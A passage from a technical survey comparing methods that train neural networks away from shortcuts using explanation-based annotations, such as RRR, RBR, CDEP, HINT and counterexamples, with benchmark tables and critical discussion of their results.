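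"Right for Better Reasons" measured convergence speed on Decoy MNIST and on a version of Toy Color with an extra patch whose colour gave away the label. Without masks, the networks reached 100% accuracy on the training data but did no better than guessing on the test data. With masks, they learned rules that worked on the test set, and RBR needed far fewer epochs (passes over the training data) than RRR. However, the curves show only one penalty strength $\lambda$ per method, and this strength affects how quickly a model abandons a shortcut.

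An epoch takes longer with RBR than with RRR. RBR's penalty contains a second-order derivative, so updating the parameters requires third-order derivatives, whereas RRR requires only second-order ones. On Decoy MNIST, Shao and colleagues report training times of 9 minutes for RBR and 7 for RRR. Assuming these times cover the same number of epochs, RBR would finish sooner if it needed fewer than about 78% as many epochs as RRR.

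Later measurements showed a larger difference. Friedrich and colleagues found that 50 epochs on Decoy MNIST took 1,009 seconds with RBR, 492 with RRR and 96 with the plain model. In speed tests by Zhang and colleagues, RBR ran at 1.7 training steps per second with VGG-16 and 7.3 with ResNet-18, about 35% and 42% fewer than RRR. With DenseNet-121, a deeper network, RBR ran out of memory on a 10-gigabyte graphics card at the same batch size. At half the speed of RRR, RBR saves time only if it converges in fewer than half as many epochs.

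### Horses, dogs and diseased leaves

The most informative part of the 2021 comparison uses photographs with shortcuts that nobody had planted. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16, pretrained on ImageNet, to distinguish horses from dogs in PASCAL VOC 2007. The model reached 99% accuracy on the training images and 87% on the test images, and its input gradients often highlighted the source tags that Lapuschkin and colleagues had found. The masks marked these tags as irrelevant.

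Their other dataset consists of photographs of leaf tissue on a nutrient solution. Some leaves were healthy, and plant scientists had infected the others with *Cercospora*, a fungus that causes leaf spots. The plain model often relied on the edge of the background, even when a diseased spot was clearly visible. Here the masks marked the background.

To test what the models relied on, Shao and colleagues altered the test images in two ways. For "counter examples" they replaced the region marked as irrelevant with random values. A model that uses the right features should stay accurate on these. For "random examples" they kept the marked region and randomised everything else, which should make such a model fail. (In XIL, counterexamples are extra training data, but these images were only for testing.)

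The table gives accuracy in percent. For PASCAL VOC this is balanced accuracy, the average of the two classes' accuracies. The gap is the counter-example accuracy minus the random-example accuracy, so a larger positive gap is better.

| Dataset and measure | Plain model | RRR | RBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, counter examples (higher is better) | 71 | 81 | 84 |
| PASCAL VOC, random examples (lower is better) | 74 | 65 | 76 |
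| PASCAL VOC, gap | −3 | 16 | 8 |
| Plant images, counter examples (higher is better) | 50 | 54 | 62 |
| Plant images, random examples (lower is better) | 70 | 54 | 51 |
| Plant images, gap | −20 | 0 | 11 |

On PASCAL VOC, the plain model was slightly more accurate when only the marked region was intact (the random examples) than when only the rest of the picture was (the counter examples). Both RRR and RBR reversed this. Shao and colleagues favour RBR because it was more accurate on the counter examples, 84% against 81%. But the gap between the two scores was twice as large for RRR, and only RRR made the model worse at classifying from the marked region. RBR scored 76% on the random examples, two points above the plain model and far above the 50% expected from guessing. The RBR model had become better at using the horse or dog, but there is no sign in these figures that it had stopped using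 the marked region.

In the heat maps, however, RBR looks better than RRR. After RBR training, the highlighted pixels lay mostly on the horse or its rider and no longer on the tag. After RRR training, they were also off the tag but overlapped little with the animal. Judging by the random examples, RRR removed more of the shortcut, and altered images are stronger evidence than heat maps, as they were for the copyright tag. But a picture made mostly of random pixels is unlike anything the model saw in training.

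The marked regions may also have contained more than the tags. Lapuschkin and colleagues found tags in one-fifth of the horse pictures. If that share applies here and no dog picture had a tag, a model that relied only on tags would correctly classify 20% of the horses and 100% of the dogs, for a balanced accuracy of 60%. All three models scored higher than that on the random examples.

The plant results favour RBR more clearly. It scored best on both measures, and its accuracy from the background alone fell to 51%, close to guessing. RRR scored 54% on both, which suggests that its model got no more from the leaf than from the background. The RBR model's 62% on the counter examples is still low. The plain model scored over 80% on unaltered test images (the paper gives both 82% and 87%). Much of that accuracy probably came from the background, and RBR recovered only part of it from the leaf.

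The table gives no spread over repeated runs, so RBR's three-point lead over RRR on the PASCAL VOC counter examples could be chance. The uncertainty about the −1 entries also applies to both datasets. If the experiments used the printed loss, the improvements came from a uniform penalty and not from the annotations. A comparison with a model trained on an all-ones mask would have settled this.

### Are influence functions reliable?

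The theory behind influence functions assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the curvature there predicts the result of retraining. Neural networks rarely meet these conditions well. *Influence functions*, an online introduction to the subject, quotes a 2022 paper by Bae and colleagues, *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*. They found that the estimates often poorly match the results of leave-one-out retraining, in which the network is trained again without one training example. The estimates are much closer to the "proximal Bregman response function", which describes how the model changes when training also penalises it for moving far from its current state. Influence functions can therefore be informative about small adjustments to an existing network even when they are wrong about retraining.

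Dropping the Hessian removes some of the usual objections to influence functions. RBR has no huge matrix to invert, and nearly flat directions in the loss cannot inflate its estimate. It also does not need a fully trained model, because the mixed derivative describes the next gradient step at any stage of training, which is convenient for a penalty that has to work from the first batch.

The mismatch with retraining remains a problem for the argument for RBR. Shao and colleagues justify the method by saying that influence functions trace a prediction through the learning algorithm back to the training data. But the term in their loss contains neither the prediction being traced nor the curvature needed to estimate the effect of retraining. It would not give that effect even for logistic regression, where the full formula is much better justified. The better match that Bae and colleagues found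 also depends on the curvature, so it does not carry over to RBR.

Ghitu and colleagues' objection to RRR also applies to RBR, because both factors in the RBR penalty are derivatives taken only at the training examples.

Other methods stay closer to the original purpose of influence functions, which is to score whole training examples. *Influence Tuning* (2021) uses these scores to train language models away from interpretations that rely on spurious patterns. In a controlled setup, it significantly outperformed baselines that used adversarial training. This result supports supervising influence in general, but not RBR's simplification of summing mixed derivatives for each pixel. Any advantage of RBR over RRR must be judged by how well the trained models perform.

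## The other main variants and the annotations each one needs

RRR and RBR both penalise derivatives with respect to single pixels in regions an annotator has marked as wrong. Other methods change the explainer, the kind of annotation, or how training uses the annotation.

### RRR with Grad-CAM

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, moved RRR's penalty from the input to the last convolutional layer. By that layer the network has combined pixels into larger visual patterns, but it still keeps track of where they are. Their right-reasons loss is

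$$\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h_{nd}}\sum_k c_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2$$

Here $h_{nd}$ is one value in the layer's output for image $n$, and $c_k$ is a weight that compensates for class imbalance. Apart from these weights, this is the RRR penalty with $h$ in place of the input $x$. As for RRR, the annotator marks regions the model should not use. In photographs of leaves, for example, the mask covered everything outside the leaf.

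Schramowski and colleagues chose $\lambda_1$ by looking at the heat maps that each value produced. This avoids relying on validation accuracy, which favours models that use shortcuts, but it selects values whose maps look right.

The loss does not actually contain a Grad-CAM map, which would also involve the layer's activations, with negative totals set to zero. In their comparison of six methods, Friedrich and colleagues penalised the map itself:

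$$L_{\text{exp}}=\sum_n\big(M_n\,\text{norm}(\text{GradCAM}_\theta(X_n))\big)^2$$

where $M_n$ is the mask and "norm" rescales the map. The two losses can disagree. Suppose a network tells horses from dogs, and a copyright tag lowers its score for "dog" without raising its score for "horse". The tag still makes "horse" more probable, but the Grad-CAM map for "horse" is blank there, so the second loss is zero. The 2020 loss sums over all classes and would normally detect the tag.

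Applying the penalty at a late layer also makes it coarse. For Decoy MNIST, Friedrich and colleagues used a small network with two 5×5 convolutions, each followed by pooling. If the pooling is the usual 2×2, the last convolutional layer has 8×8 cells, and each cell depends on a 14×14 patch of the image. A corner cell therefore depends on part of the digit as well as the grey square. Each square affects four cells, but scaling its 4×4 mask down to the 8×8 grid would mark only about one of them.

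In return, training is faster. The penalty needs second-order derivatives, as RRR's does, but only back to the last convolutional layer. Friedrich and colleagues' Grad-CAM version took 291 seconds to train for fifty epochs on Decoy MNIST, about 40% less time than RRR.

### Contextual decomposition explanation penalisation

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, introduced contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP), which avoids gradients as explanations altogether. Its explainer, contextual decomposition, takes a group of input features and splits the network's class scores into two parts:

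$$g(x)=\beta(x)+\gamma(x)$$

The first part, $\beta$, is what the group contributes, and $\gamma$ is everything else. The algorithm makes this split at the input and carries both parts through the network layer by layer.

In the two-feature logistic model from the earlier sections, the weights are $(1,2)$ and the input is $(0.197,1)$, so contextual decomposition splits the score of 2.197 into 2 from the shortcut ($\beta$) and 0.197 from the relevant feature ($\gamma$). If the shortcut's value were 0, its contribution $\beta$ would be 0 too, but the gradient of the score with respect to the shortcut would still be 2, because changing the shortcut would still change the score.

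The CDEP loss is

$$-\sum_{i,c}y_{i,c}\log f_\theta(x_i)_c\;+\;\lambda\sum_i\sum_S\big\lVert\beta(x_{i,S})-\text{expl}_{x_{i,S}}\big\rVert_1$$

The first term is cross-entropy. In the second, $S$ runs over the feature groups the annotator specified for training example $i$, and $\text{expl}_{x_{i,S}}$ is the importance group $S$ should have. Rieger and colleagues convert the scores to probabilities before comparing them with this target. For a shortcut, the target is zero, which makes CDEP a penalty method.

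A person can mark the groups by hand, but a rule often takes less work. Rieger and colleagues added words to film reviews to indicate whether each review was positive or negative, then set the importance of those words to zero, using only a list of words as annotation. With "text" added to positive reviews and "video" to negative ones, CDEP raised accuracy on unbiased test reviews from 56.6% to 75.4%. When "the" and "a" indicated the class, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.2%. With "he" and "she", it rose from 64.2% to 78.0%, measured only on test sentences that contained those pronouns.

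The target importance can also be nonzero. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, Rieger and colleagues trained a network to give race *more* importance, so that it could learn how race is related to the other features. They measured how often the model recommended jail for people who did not go on to reoffend. That rate fell from 47% to 39% for black defendants and from 22% to 20% for white defendants, with accuracy almost unchanged. Hiding race from the model instead gave rates of 44% and 23%. The only annotation this method needed was one instruction about one column of the table.

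CDEP computes its explanation during the forward pass, so ordinary backpropagation can optimise the loss without taking a gradient of a gradient. A developer can also save time and memory by freezing a pretrained network's early layers and training only the last few. Rieger and colleagues argue that gradient penalties more than double memory use, while CDEP adds only a small constant amount. But the advantage depends on freezing layers, and in their own test on Decoy MNIST, CDEP took about as much time and memory as other methods. Friedrich and colleagues measured 451 seconds for CDEP, slightly less than for RRR, but found that it used the most graphics memory of the six methods.

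### Human importance-aware network tuning

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, developed human importance-aware network tuning (HINT) for models that answer questions about pictures. These models often guess from the question alone. For example, they answer "yellow" when asked the colour of some bananas, even if the bananas are green. The shortcut lies in the wording, which the model needs to understand the question, so annotators have no region of the picture to mark as wrong. HINT instead rewards the model for relying on the parts of the picture that people used.

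The annotations came from an earlier project in which people saw a question and a blurred picture, and sharpened parts of the picture until they could answer. The resulting attention maps cover 40,554 picture-question pairs, about 6% of the dataset. HINT uses these maps in three steps.

1. **Score each region by human attention.** An object detector proposes regions of the picture. For each region, HINT calculates the average attention inside it, $E_{\text{in}}$, and outside it, $E_{\text{out}}$. The region's score is $E_{\text{in}}/(E_{\text{in}}+E_{\text{out}})$, so 0.5 means that people attended to it no more than to the rest of the picture.
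2. **Score each region by the network's gradients.** HINT takes the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the features that describe region $r$, and sums it to get $\alpha_r$. It uses the correct answer even when the model has predicted another one, because nobody can define good evidence for a wrong answer.
3. **Compare the two rankings.** HINT finds every pair of regions that the network ranks in the opposite order to people. Calling this set of pairs $\mathcal S$, the loss is

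$$\sum_{(r',r)\in\mathcal S}\lvert\alpha_{r'}-\alpha_r\rvert\;+\;\lambda L_{\text{task}}$$

Here $\lambda$ multiplies the prediction loss, so, unlike in the other methods, a larger $\lambda$ makes the explanations matter less. Selvaraju and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10 for question answering. They compared rankings because human scores lie between 0 and 1 while the network's have no fixed range.

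Suppose people rank the bananas above the fruit stand and the stand above a shopper, while the network scores them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. All three pairs are in the wrong order, and the loss is $0.3+0.4+0.1=0.8$. If training changes the scores to 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, the order is right and the loss is zero, even though the shopper still matters almost as much to the network as the bananas. The ranking also compares only image regions with one another, so it does not directly limit how much the model relies on the question.

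Selvaraju and colleagues tested HINT on VQA-CP, a benchmark in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test data. HINT raised the model's accuracy by about 7 points, to 46.73%. They also applied the ranking loss to the model's attention weights, which determine how much each region feeds into the later layers, but this did not reduce the reliance on wording. They argue this is because the later layers can still produce an answer without using the picture, whereas gradients reflect the whole path from region to answer.

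Later benchmarks used a simpler loss under the same name. Friedrich and colleagues define HINT as

$$L_{\text{exp}}=\frac1N\sum_{n}\big(\text{norm}(\text{GradCAM}_\theta(X_n))-M_n\big)^2$$

with ones in $M_n$ on the right region and zeros elsewhere. This loss asks the map to reach its full value across the whole marked region, instead of asking only for the right order. It also penalises any highlighting outside that region, because the target there is zero. Friedrich and colleagues describe HINT as a reward method that is not explicitly trained to avoid the shortcut, but by this formula a highlighted grey square does add to the loss. The two versions differ enough that results for the squared-error loss are weak evidence about the original.

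### Counterexamples

CAIPI changes the training data, whereas the methods so far change the loss. Teso and Kersting (2019) introduced it together with the XIL framework in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*.

CAIPI follows the XIL loop, with LIME as the explainer. LIME's random sampling can give different explanations of the same prediction, so Teso and Kersting ran it ten times and kept the components (such as words or image patches) that appeared most often. If the prediction is wrong, the person corrects only the label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, they mark the highlighted components that should be irrelevant.

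CAIPI then makes $c$ counterexamples (altered copies with the same label) for each marked component. The component's new value can be random, a chosen alternative, or taken from another training example of the same class. (Taking it from the same class achieves nothing if the shortcut has the same value throughout the class.)

The two-feature model shows why this works. Changing the shortcut from 1 to −1 gives a counterexample $(0.197,-1)$ that still has label 1, but its score is −1.803, so the model gets it wrong. Training now has a reason to lower the weight on the shortcut, $w_2$. Teso and Kersting make the argument for classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible margin. If two copies both lie on the margin, they must have the same score:

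$$0.197\,w_1+w_2=0.197\,w_1-w_2\quad\Rightarrow\quad w_2=0$$

Counterexamples on the margin generally push the weights towards being perpendicular to the direction in which the copies differ. RRR's penalty is meant to have a similar effect, but counterexamples achieve it with ordinary labelled data.

Teso and Kersting compared the two approaches on Decoy Fashion-MNIST, using a fully connected network and simulated, error-free corrections. Test accuracy was 48.2% without corrections, 82.1% with one counterexample per training image, 85.1% with three and 85.8% with five, compared with 85.3% for RRR. Adding five counterexamples per image made the training set six times as large.

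The model also has to be able to express the right rule without relying on another rule as well. Teso and Kersting tried CAIPI on Toy Color with two linear support vector machines. Counterexamples had little effect on the standard version, which could spread its weight over both the corner rule and the top-row rule. A sparse version, which sets most weights to zero, moved clearly towards whichever rule the corrections favoured.

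Counterexamples have two further weaknesses. The label must stay correct after the change, which is easy to guarantee for a grey square but harder when the marked region overlaps the object. The procedure also alters only one component at a time, so if LIME splits a copyright tag into two patches, each copy still contains half of the tag, which may be enough to predict the label. The Decoy Fashion-MNIST test avoided this problem by randomising all the decoy pixels together.

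### Attribution priors

The methods above all use annotations about particular features. In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), Erion and colleagues instead proposed constraints on the general form of an explanation, which don't require anyone to mark individual examples. Such a constraint, or "attribution prior", can favour scores that vary smoothly across neighbouring features, or explanations in which only a few features have high scores.

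Erion and colleagues' explainer, expected gradients, averages gradients at points between the input and reference examples from the training data. This makes it less affected than a single input gradient by regions where the output is nearly flat. It also satisfies "completeness", meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the reference examples. They report consistent gains on image, gene-expression and health-care data. But smoothness and sparsity do not identify a shortcut, since a map that lies entirely on a small copyright tag is both smooth and sparse. To remove a known shortcut with expected gradients, someone still has to specify which features are wrong.

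### What each method requires

The table lists the requirements of every method in the family. "Order of derivatives" is the highest order of derivative needed to update a neural network's parameters during training.

| Method | Explainer | What the annotator marks | How the annotation enters training | Order of derivatives | Models supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | Input gradient | Wrong features or pixels | Penalty | Second | Any differentiable model |
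| RBR | Influence-function term times input gradient | Wrong features or pixels | Penalty | Third | Models differentiable often enough, mainly neural networks |
| RRR with Grad-CAM | Gradient at the last convolutional layer, or the Grad-CAM map | Wrong regions | Penalty | Second | Convolutional networks |
| CDEP | Contextual decomposition | Groups of features, each with a target importance (usually zero) | Penalty, or reward if the target is high | First | Neural networks |
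| HINT, ranking loss | Gradient with respect to region features | Graded map of human attention | Reward | Second | Differentiable models that take regions as input |
| HINT, squared error | Grad-CAM map | The whole right region | Reward, plus a penalty outside the region | Second | Convolutional networks |
| Counterexamples (CAIPI) | LIME, or any other | Wrong components among those highlighted | Added data | First | Any model |
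| Attribution priors | Expected gradients | Nothing, for smoothness or sparsity | Penalty on the form of the explanation | Second | Differentiable models |

### Naming wrong regions and right regions

Most methods in the table need annotations of wrong regions, which are often easier to mark than right ones, as with the leaf photographs. A plant biologist knows that the background is never a sign of disease, so a single judgement supplies a mask for every picture. Marking the right region would require outlining the diseased tissue in each picture separately. In the early stages of infection there may be nothing visible to outline, and Schramowski and colleagues note that even an expert cannot be certain what a valid explanation would look like. The interactive loop makes marking wrong regions easier still, because the person only has to react to what the explanation highlights.

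A mask of the leaf and a mask of the background contain the same information, but the losses that use them have different effects. A penalty on the background lets the model use any part of the leaf, including a single diseased spot. Squared-error HINT with the leaf as its target trains the map to cover the whole leaf, even if only one spot matters. So unlike the penalty, this kind of reward requires annotators to know which part of the leaf matters.

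Right regions are easier to obtain when someone has already drawn them. Image captioning had no human attention maps, so Selvaraju and colleagues used existing outlines of 80 kinds of object and matched 830 caption words to them. Right regions are also the practical choice when nobody knows what the shortcut is, or when it lies outside the picture, as with the bananas. Schramowski and colleagues say that both right and wrong reasons are harder to define in text than in images.

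A penalty leaves the model free to use any region that isn't marked. When Friedrich and colleagues penalised coloured patches in photographs of skin, the revised model's heat maps highlighted the dark corners of the pictures, another possible shortcut that they had not known about. Rewarding attention to the right region gives some protection against unknown shortcuts outside it, because more attention there means less elsewhere, but it gives none against shortcuts inside that region.

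### When the shortcut and the object share pixels

Rieger and colleagues tested this last situation with ColorMNIST, a version of MNIST in which each digit has its own colour. They inverted the colours in the test set, so a model that relies on colour does worse than guessing. They compared CDEP with RRR and expected gradients on this dataset and on Decoy MNIST. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over thirty runs.

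| Dataset | Labels only | CDEP | RRR | Expected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 60.1 ± 5.1 | 97.2 ± 0.8 | 99.0 ± 1.0 | 97.8 ± 0.2 |
| ColorMNIST | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 31.0 ± 2.3 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 10.0 ± 0.1 |

All three methods worked on Decoy MNIST, and Rieger and colleagues regard them as roughly equal there. The square and the digit occupy different pixels in this dataset, so a mask can cover the square without touching the digit.

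No such mask exists for ColorMNIST, because the pixels that show a digit's colour also show its shape. Marking them as wrong trains the model to ignore the whole digit, and leaving them unmarked lets it use the colour. Marking them as right does not help, because a model that reads only the colour is already using those pixels. Separate masks for the red, green and blue values would have the same problem, since each value carries information about both colour and shape. The tank photographs in Ross's thesis present the same difficulty, but ColorMNIST lets researchers measure it.

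RRR made no difference on this dataset. Expected gradients reached 10% accuracy, the same as guessing among ten digits, but only when the penalty was so strong that the model gave the same answer for every image.

CDEP did better because it can score groups of features. A single pixel can reveal a colour, but a shape only shows across many pixels. Rieger and colleagues therefore sampled individual pixels from the area where digits usually appear and set the importance of each one alone to zero, which still let the model use combinations of pixels. Accuracy rose to 31%, three times the level of guessing but far below the 97% that CDEP reached on Decoy MNIST, so the model still relied heavily on colour.

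This experiment used no manual annotations. The supervision came from knowing how colour and shape differ, and Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who knew the shortcut was colour could have removed it by converting the images to a single channel. Many real shortcuts that overlap the object, such as lighting or texture, cannot be reduced to single pixels as easily, which is one reason for methods that penalise concepts instead of regions.

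## Six methods compared on planted shortcuts

The papers that introduced these methods used different networks, and most compared the new method with only one or two others. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2023) ran the same tests on six methods in *A typology for exploring the mitigation of shortcut behaviour*, the journal version of the 2022 preprint that supplied the general training objective. The six are RRR, RRR with Grad-CAM, RBR, CDEP, HINT with the squared-error loss, and counterexamples in which random values replace the marked pixels.

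The tests use Decoy MNIST and Decoy Fashion-MNIST, the two datasets with grey corner squares. The small network has two convolutional layers with 20 and 50 channels, followed by two fully connected layers. Friedrich and colleagues trained the network on 60,000 images for 50 epochs, in batches of 256, and ran each experiment five times.

### Accuracy with correct masks

In the basic test, every training image had a correct mask or, for the counterexample method, one altered copy. The table gives accuracy in percent on 10,000 test images, with the standard deviation over the five runs. The "recovered" columns show the percentage of the accuracy lost to the squares that each method restored. A value of 100% means the model is as accurate as a plain network on images without squares.

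| Method | Decoy MNIST | Recovered | Decoy Fashion-MNIST | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model, no squares | 98.8 ± 0.1 | – | 89.1 ± 0.5 | – |
| Plain model | 78.9 ± 1.1 | 0% | 58.3 ± 2.5 | 0% |
| RRR | 98.8 ± 0.1 | 100% | 89.4 ± 0.4 | 101% |
| RRR with Grad-CAM | 97.4 ± 0.7 | 93% | 78.6 ± 4.0 | 66% |
| RBR | 99.1 ± 0.1 | 102% | 87.6 ± 0.8 | 95% |
| CDEP | 97.1 ± 0.7 | 91% | 76.7 ± 3.5 | 60% |
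| HINT | 96.6 ± 0.4 | 89% | 58.2 ± 2.3 | 0% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 ± 0.2 | 101% | 87.7 ± 0.8 | 95% |

With only five runs, a rough check is whether the gap between two methods exceeds the sum of their standard deviations. On Decoy MNIST, RBR, counterexamples and RRR each beat the other three methods by more than that. Among the top three, only RBR's lead over RRR passes the check, and that lead is 0.3 points, or 30 test images. None of the gaps between CDEP, HINT and RRR with Grad-CAM pass.

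The methods differ more on Decoy Fashion-MNIST. RRR is the most accurate, and its lead of nearly two points over RBR and counterexamples passes the check. RBR and counterexamples are indistinguishable, and both are about nine points ahead of RRR with Grad-CAM. The two-point gap between RRR with Grad-CAM and CDEP could easily be chance. HINT does no better than the plain model.

CDEP and RRR with Grad-CAM left test accuracy far below that of a clean network. They also fitted the training images less well, scoring about 90% against 98.7% for plain RRR, so their right-reasons losses interfered with learning the labels.

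For these figures, Friedrich and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 1,000,000 and kept the one with the highest test accuracy. The test set is unconfounded, so this choice uses information that a developer facing an unknown shortcut would not have. Choosing the best of several scores also inflates the result slightly, and the counterexample method did not benefit from this because it has no $\lambda$. This selection could explain RBR's lead over RRR, which is only 30 images. CDEP might have done better with a larger $\lambda$, since its best value on both datasets was the largest one tried.

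On Decoy MNIST, CDEP and RRR score within 0.2 points of the accuracies Rieger and colleagues measured. But the plain model in Rieger and colleagues' experiment was much less accurate, so CDEP gained 37 points there and 18 here.

### HINT's odd result on Decoy Fashion-MNIST

Friedrich and colleagues suspect that HINT failed on the clothing images because rewarding the right region is not enough to overcome the shortcut. Their test with incomplete masks casts doubt on this, since HINT gained 21.0 ± 4.4 points over the plain model when half of each garment was marked but lost 0.1 when the whole garment was marked. A misprint is unlikely, because the preprint has matching figures in two tables and discusses the failure in the text.

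The choice of $\lambda$ may be part of the reason. HINT used 1,000 on Decoy MNIST but only 0.1 on Decoy Fashion-MNIST, which may have made the right-reasons loss too weak to have much effect. HINT's training accuracy on Decoy Fashion-MNIST was 99.0%, close to the plain model's 99.5%, which is consistent with the network still relying on the squares. But the preprint lists a single value per dataset for all experiments, so the half masks presumably worked with the same small $\lambda$.

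The shape of the masks could also matter. Clothes fill more of the frame than digits do, so a mask of a whole coat may reach the corners where the squares are. HINT would then reward the network for using the shortcut. A mask of half the coat would reach fewer corners. Both explanations are guesses, and testing the second would require a run with the squares kept clear of the garment masks. Until then, the result is weak evidence against reward methods in general.

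### The wrong-reason score

Accuracy shows whether a model still depends on the shade of the square, but not what its explanations highlight. To measure that, Friedrich and colleagues introduced the wrong-reason score:

$$\text{WR}(X,M)=\frac{\sum_d b_\alpha\big(\text{norm}^{+}(\text{expl}_\theta(X))\big)_d\;M_d}{\sum_d M_d}$$

$M$ is the annotation mask, with ones on the wrong region. The function $\text{norm}^{+}$ sets negative explanation values to zero and rescales the rest to lie between 0 and 1. Then $b_\alpha$ sets values above a threshold $\alpha$ to one and the rest to zero. Friedrich and colleagues suggest setting $\alpha$ to the average pixel value over all explanation maps for the test set. The score is the fraction of marked pixels that end up as ones.

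A decoy square has 16 marked pixels. Suppose, for example, that the threshold is 0.2 and four of the pixels have rescaled values of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.25, while the other twelve are at 0.19. The score is $4/16 = 25\%$. If the four bright pixels all rose to 1, the score would stay at 25%, but if the other twelve rose to 0.21, the score would jump to 100%. The score therefore measures how much of the region is highlighted and largely ignores how strongly it is highlighted.

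Because of the rescaling, a method that shrank every value in the map by the same factor would leave a fixed-threshold score unchanged, even if the output had become much less sensitive to the square.

Setting negative values to zero can hide a shortcut when the explainer is the input gradient. The square for a 9 is almost black, so if a network relies on the square's shade, brightening the square would lower the network's score for "9". The gradient of that score would then be negative across the square, and the formula would give a wrong-reason score of zero even if the network relied on the square completely. The published formula has this gap, even if the code avoids it.

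Friedrich and colleagues averaged the score over the test images for input gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME. The plain model scored high. RRR lowered the score most on input gradients, and RRR with Grad-CAM lowered it most on Grad-CAM maps. Each also lowered the score on the other's explainer, but by less. None of the six methods used LIME in its loss, and LIME maps still highlighted the squares heavily after every correction, though less than before.

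Friedrich and colleagues call this overfitting to the explainer used in training. The evidence comes mainly from the two RRR variants. HINT trains on Grad-CAM maps but did not lower the score much, perhaps because it rewards the right region. CDEP did not lower it much either, but the comparison left out contextual decomposition, the explainer CDEP trains on, so it could not show whether CDEP follows the same pattern.

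The researchers also looked through 200 randomly generated maps for each combination of method and explainer. The maps often contradicted one another. For the RRR model, input gradients left the corner blank while other explainers highlighted it. For the plain model on Decoy MNIST, the Grad-CAM map did not highlight the square, although the square lowered that model's accuracy by 20 points.

In cases like these, accuracy is the better evidence. The RRR model scored 98.8% with random shades, exactly what a plain network scored with no squares at all, so the shade can hardly have affected its predictions. The highlighted corners in its other maps look like false alarms from the explainers. And the plain model's Grad-CAM map is a miss, which anyone auditing a network with Grad-CAM alone would have taken for a clean result. (On the skin-lesion photographs in the same study, the score fell without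 any gain in accuracy.)

A low score also doesn't show what the model uses instead. The researchers inspected input-gradient maps of the Decoy MNIST model trained with the Grad-CAM penalty and found that penalising the wrong region had not made the model rely on the right one.

### Masks in the wrong place

Annotators make mistakes, so Friedrich and colleagues also tested the methods with faulty masks. "Arbitrary" masks marked a 5×3-pixel rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom rows, away from both the object and the square. These masks contain no useful information, so they should not change accuracy. "Incomplete" masks covered half of the correct region. The table gives the change in test accuracy from the plain model, in percentage points.

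| Method | MNIST, correct | MNIST, half | MNIST, arbitrary | Fashion, correct | Fashion, half | Fashion, arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 ± 6.4 | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 ± 4.4 |
| RRR with Grad-CAM | +18.5 | +9.5 | −4.2 ± 6.1 | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 ± 4.4 |
| RBR | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 ± 39.6 | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 ± 24.5 |
| CDEP | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 ± 1.7 | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 ± 4.8 |
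| HINT | +17.7 | +17.7 | +4.1 ± 9.0 | −0.1 | +21.0 | −3.2 ± 18.2 |
| Counterexamples | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 ± 3.0 | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 ± 3.9 |

CDEP gained almost as much from arbitrary masks as from correct ones, so little of its benefit to this network came from the annotator's knowledge of where the shortcut was. Marking the actual square instead of a meaningless rectangle added only 0.4 points on Decoy MNIST and 6.2 on Decoy Fashion-MNIST, compared with 16.6 and 29.7 for RRR. Friedrich and colleagues presume that CDEP fails the sanity check.

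They also tried empty masks, with nothing marked. CDEP's gains there were 3.5 ± 4.5 points on Decoy MNIST and 6.0 ± 8.7 on Decoy Fashion-MNIST. They regard these gains as a further warning sign, but both are within the noise. CDEP seems to need a marked region, though the region's location matters far less than it should.

A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so a penalty on one patch also changes how the network processes the corners. This might explain some of CDEP's gain, but RRR penalises the same patch in the same network and gained very little. RRR with Grad-CAM has a milder form of the problem on Decoy Fashion-MNIST, where arbitrary masks gave about 40% of the benefit of correct ones.

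By contrast, arbitrary masks made RBR much worse than the plain model on average. The large spread suggests that some runs failed completely while others were fine. If two of the five Decoy MNIST runs had dropped to the 10% expected from guessing and the other three had gained about nine points, the average change would be −22 points and the standard deviation about 40, close to the reported figures. The Decoy Fashion-MNIST result fits four failures out of five. Friedrich and colleagues also presume that training collapsed.

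A collapse is easier for a developer to deal with than CDEP's behaviour. A network that guesses among ten classes also does badly on ordinary validation data, so the failure is obvious. But a CDEP model trained on misplaced masks would appear to have been corrected, so the annotator would never learn that the masks were wrong.

### Masks that cover half the shortcut

Friedrich and colleagues describe incomplete masks as working nearly as well as correct ones for every method except counterexamples. On Decoy MNIST, this is true of RRR, CDEP and HINT, and roughly true of RBR, but RRR with Grad-CAM kept only about half of its gain. On Decoy Fashion-MNIST, RRR kept 78% of its gain, RRR with Grad-CAM 61% and RBR 55%. CDEP kept 91%, but it did nearly as well with meaningless masks, so this result doesn't show that it is robust to incomplete ones.

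Counterexamples kept a third of their gain on Decoy MNIST and 12% on Decoy Fashion-MNIST. They have the same weakness here as with the copyright tag split into two patches, described earlier. Each altered copy keeps half of the square, and those eight pixels in the original shade are enough to reveal the label. The penalty methods are less vulnerable, possibly because the filters that respond to the marked half of the square also respond to the unmarked half.

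People who mark a real shortcut by hand often miss part of it. With counterexamples, it is therefore safer to mark too much than too little, as long as the object stays recognisable.

### How many masks the methods need

Friedrich and colleagues next gave the network masks for only a random subset of the images. More masks helped every method, but a small fraction was enough for a good correction. RRR needed only a few dozen masks, covering less than 0.1% of the training images. Counterexamples needed considerably more than the other methods.

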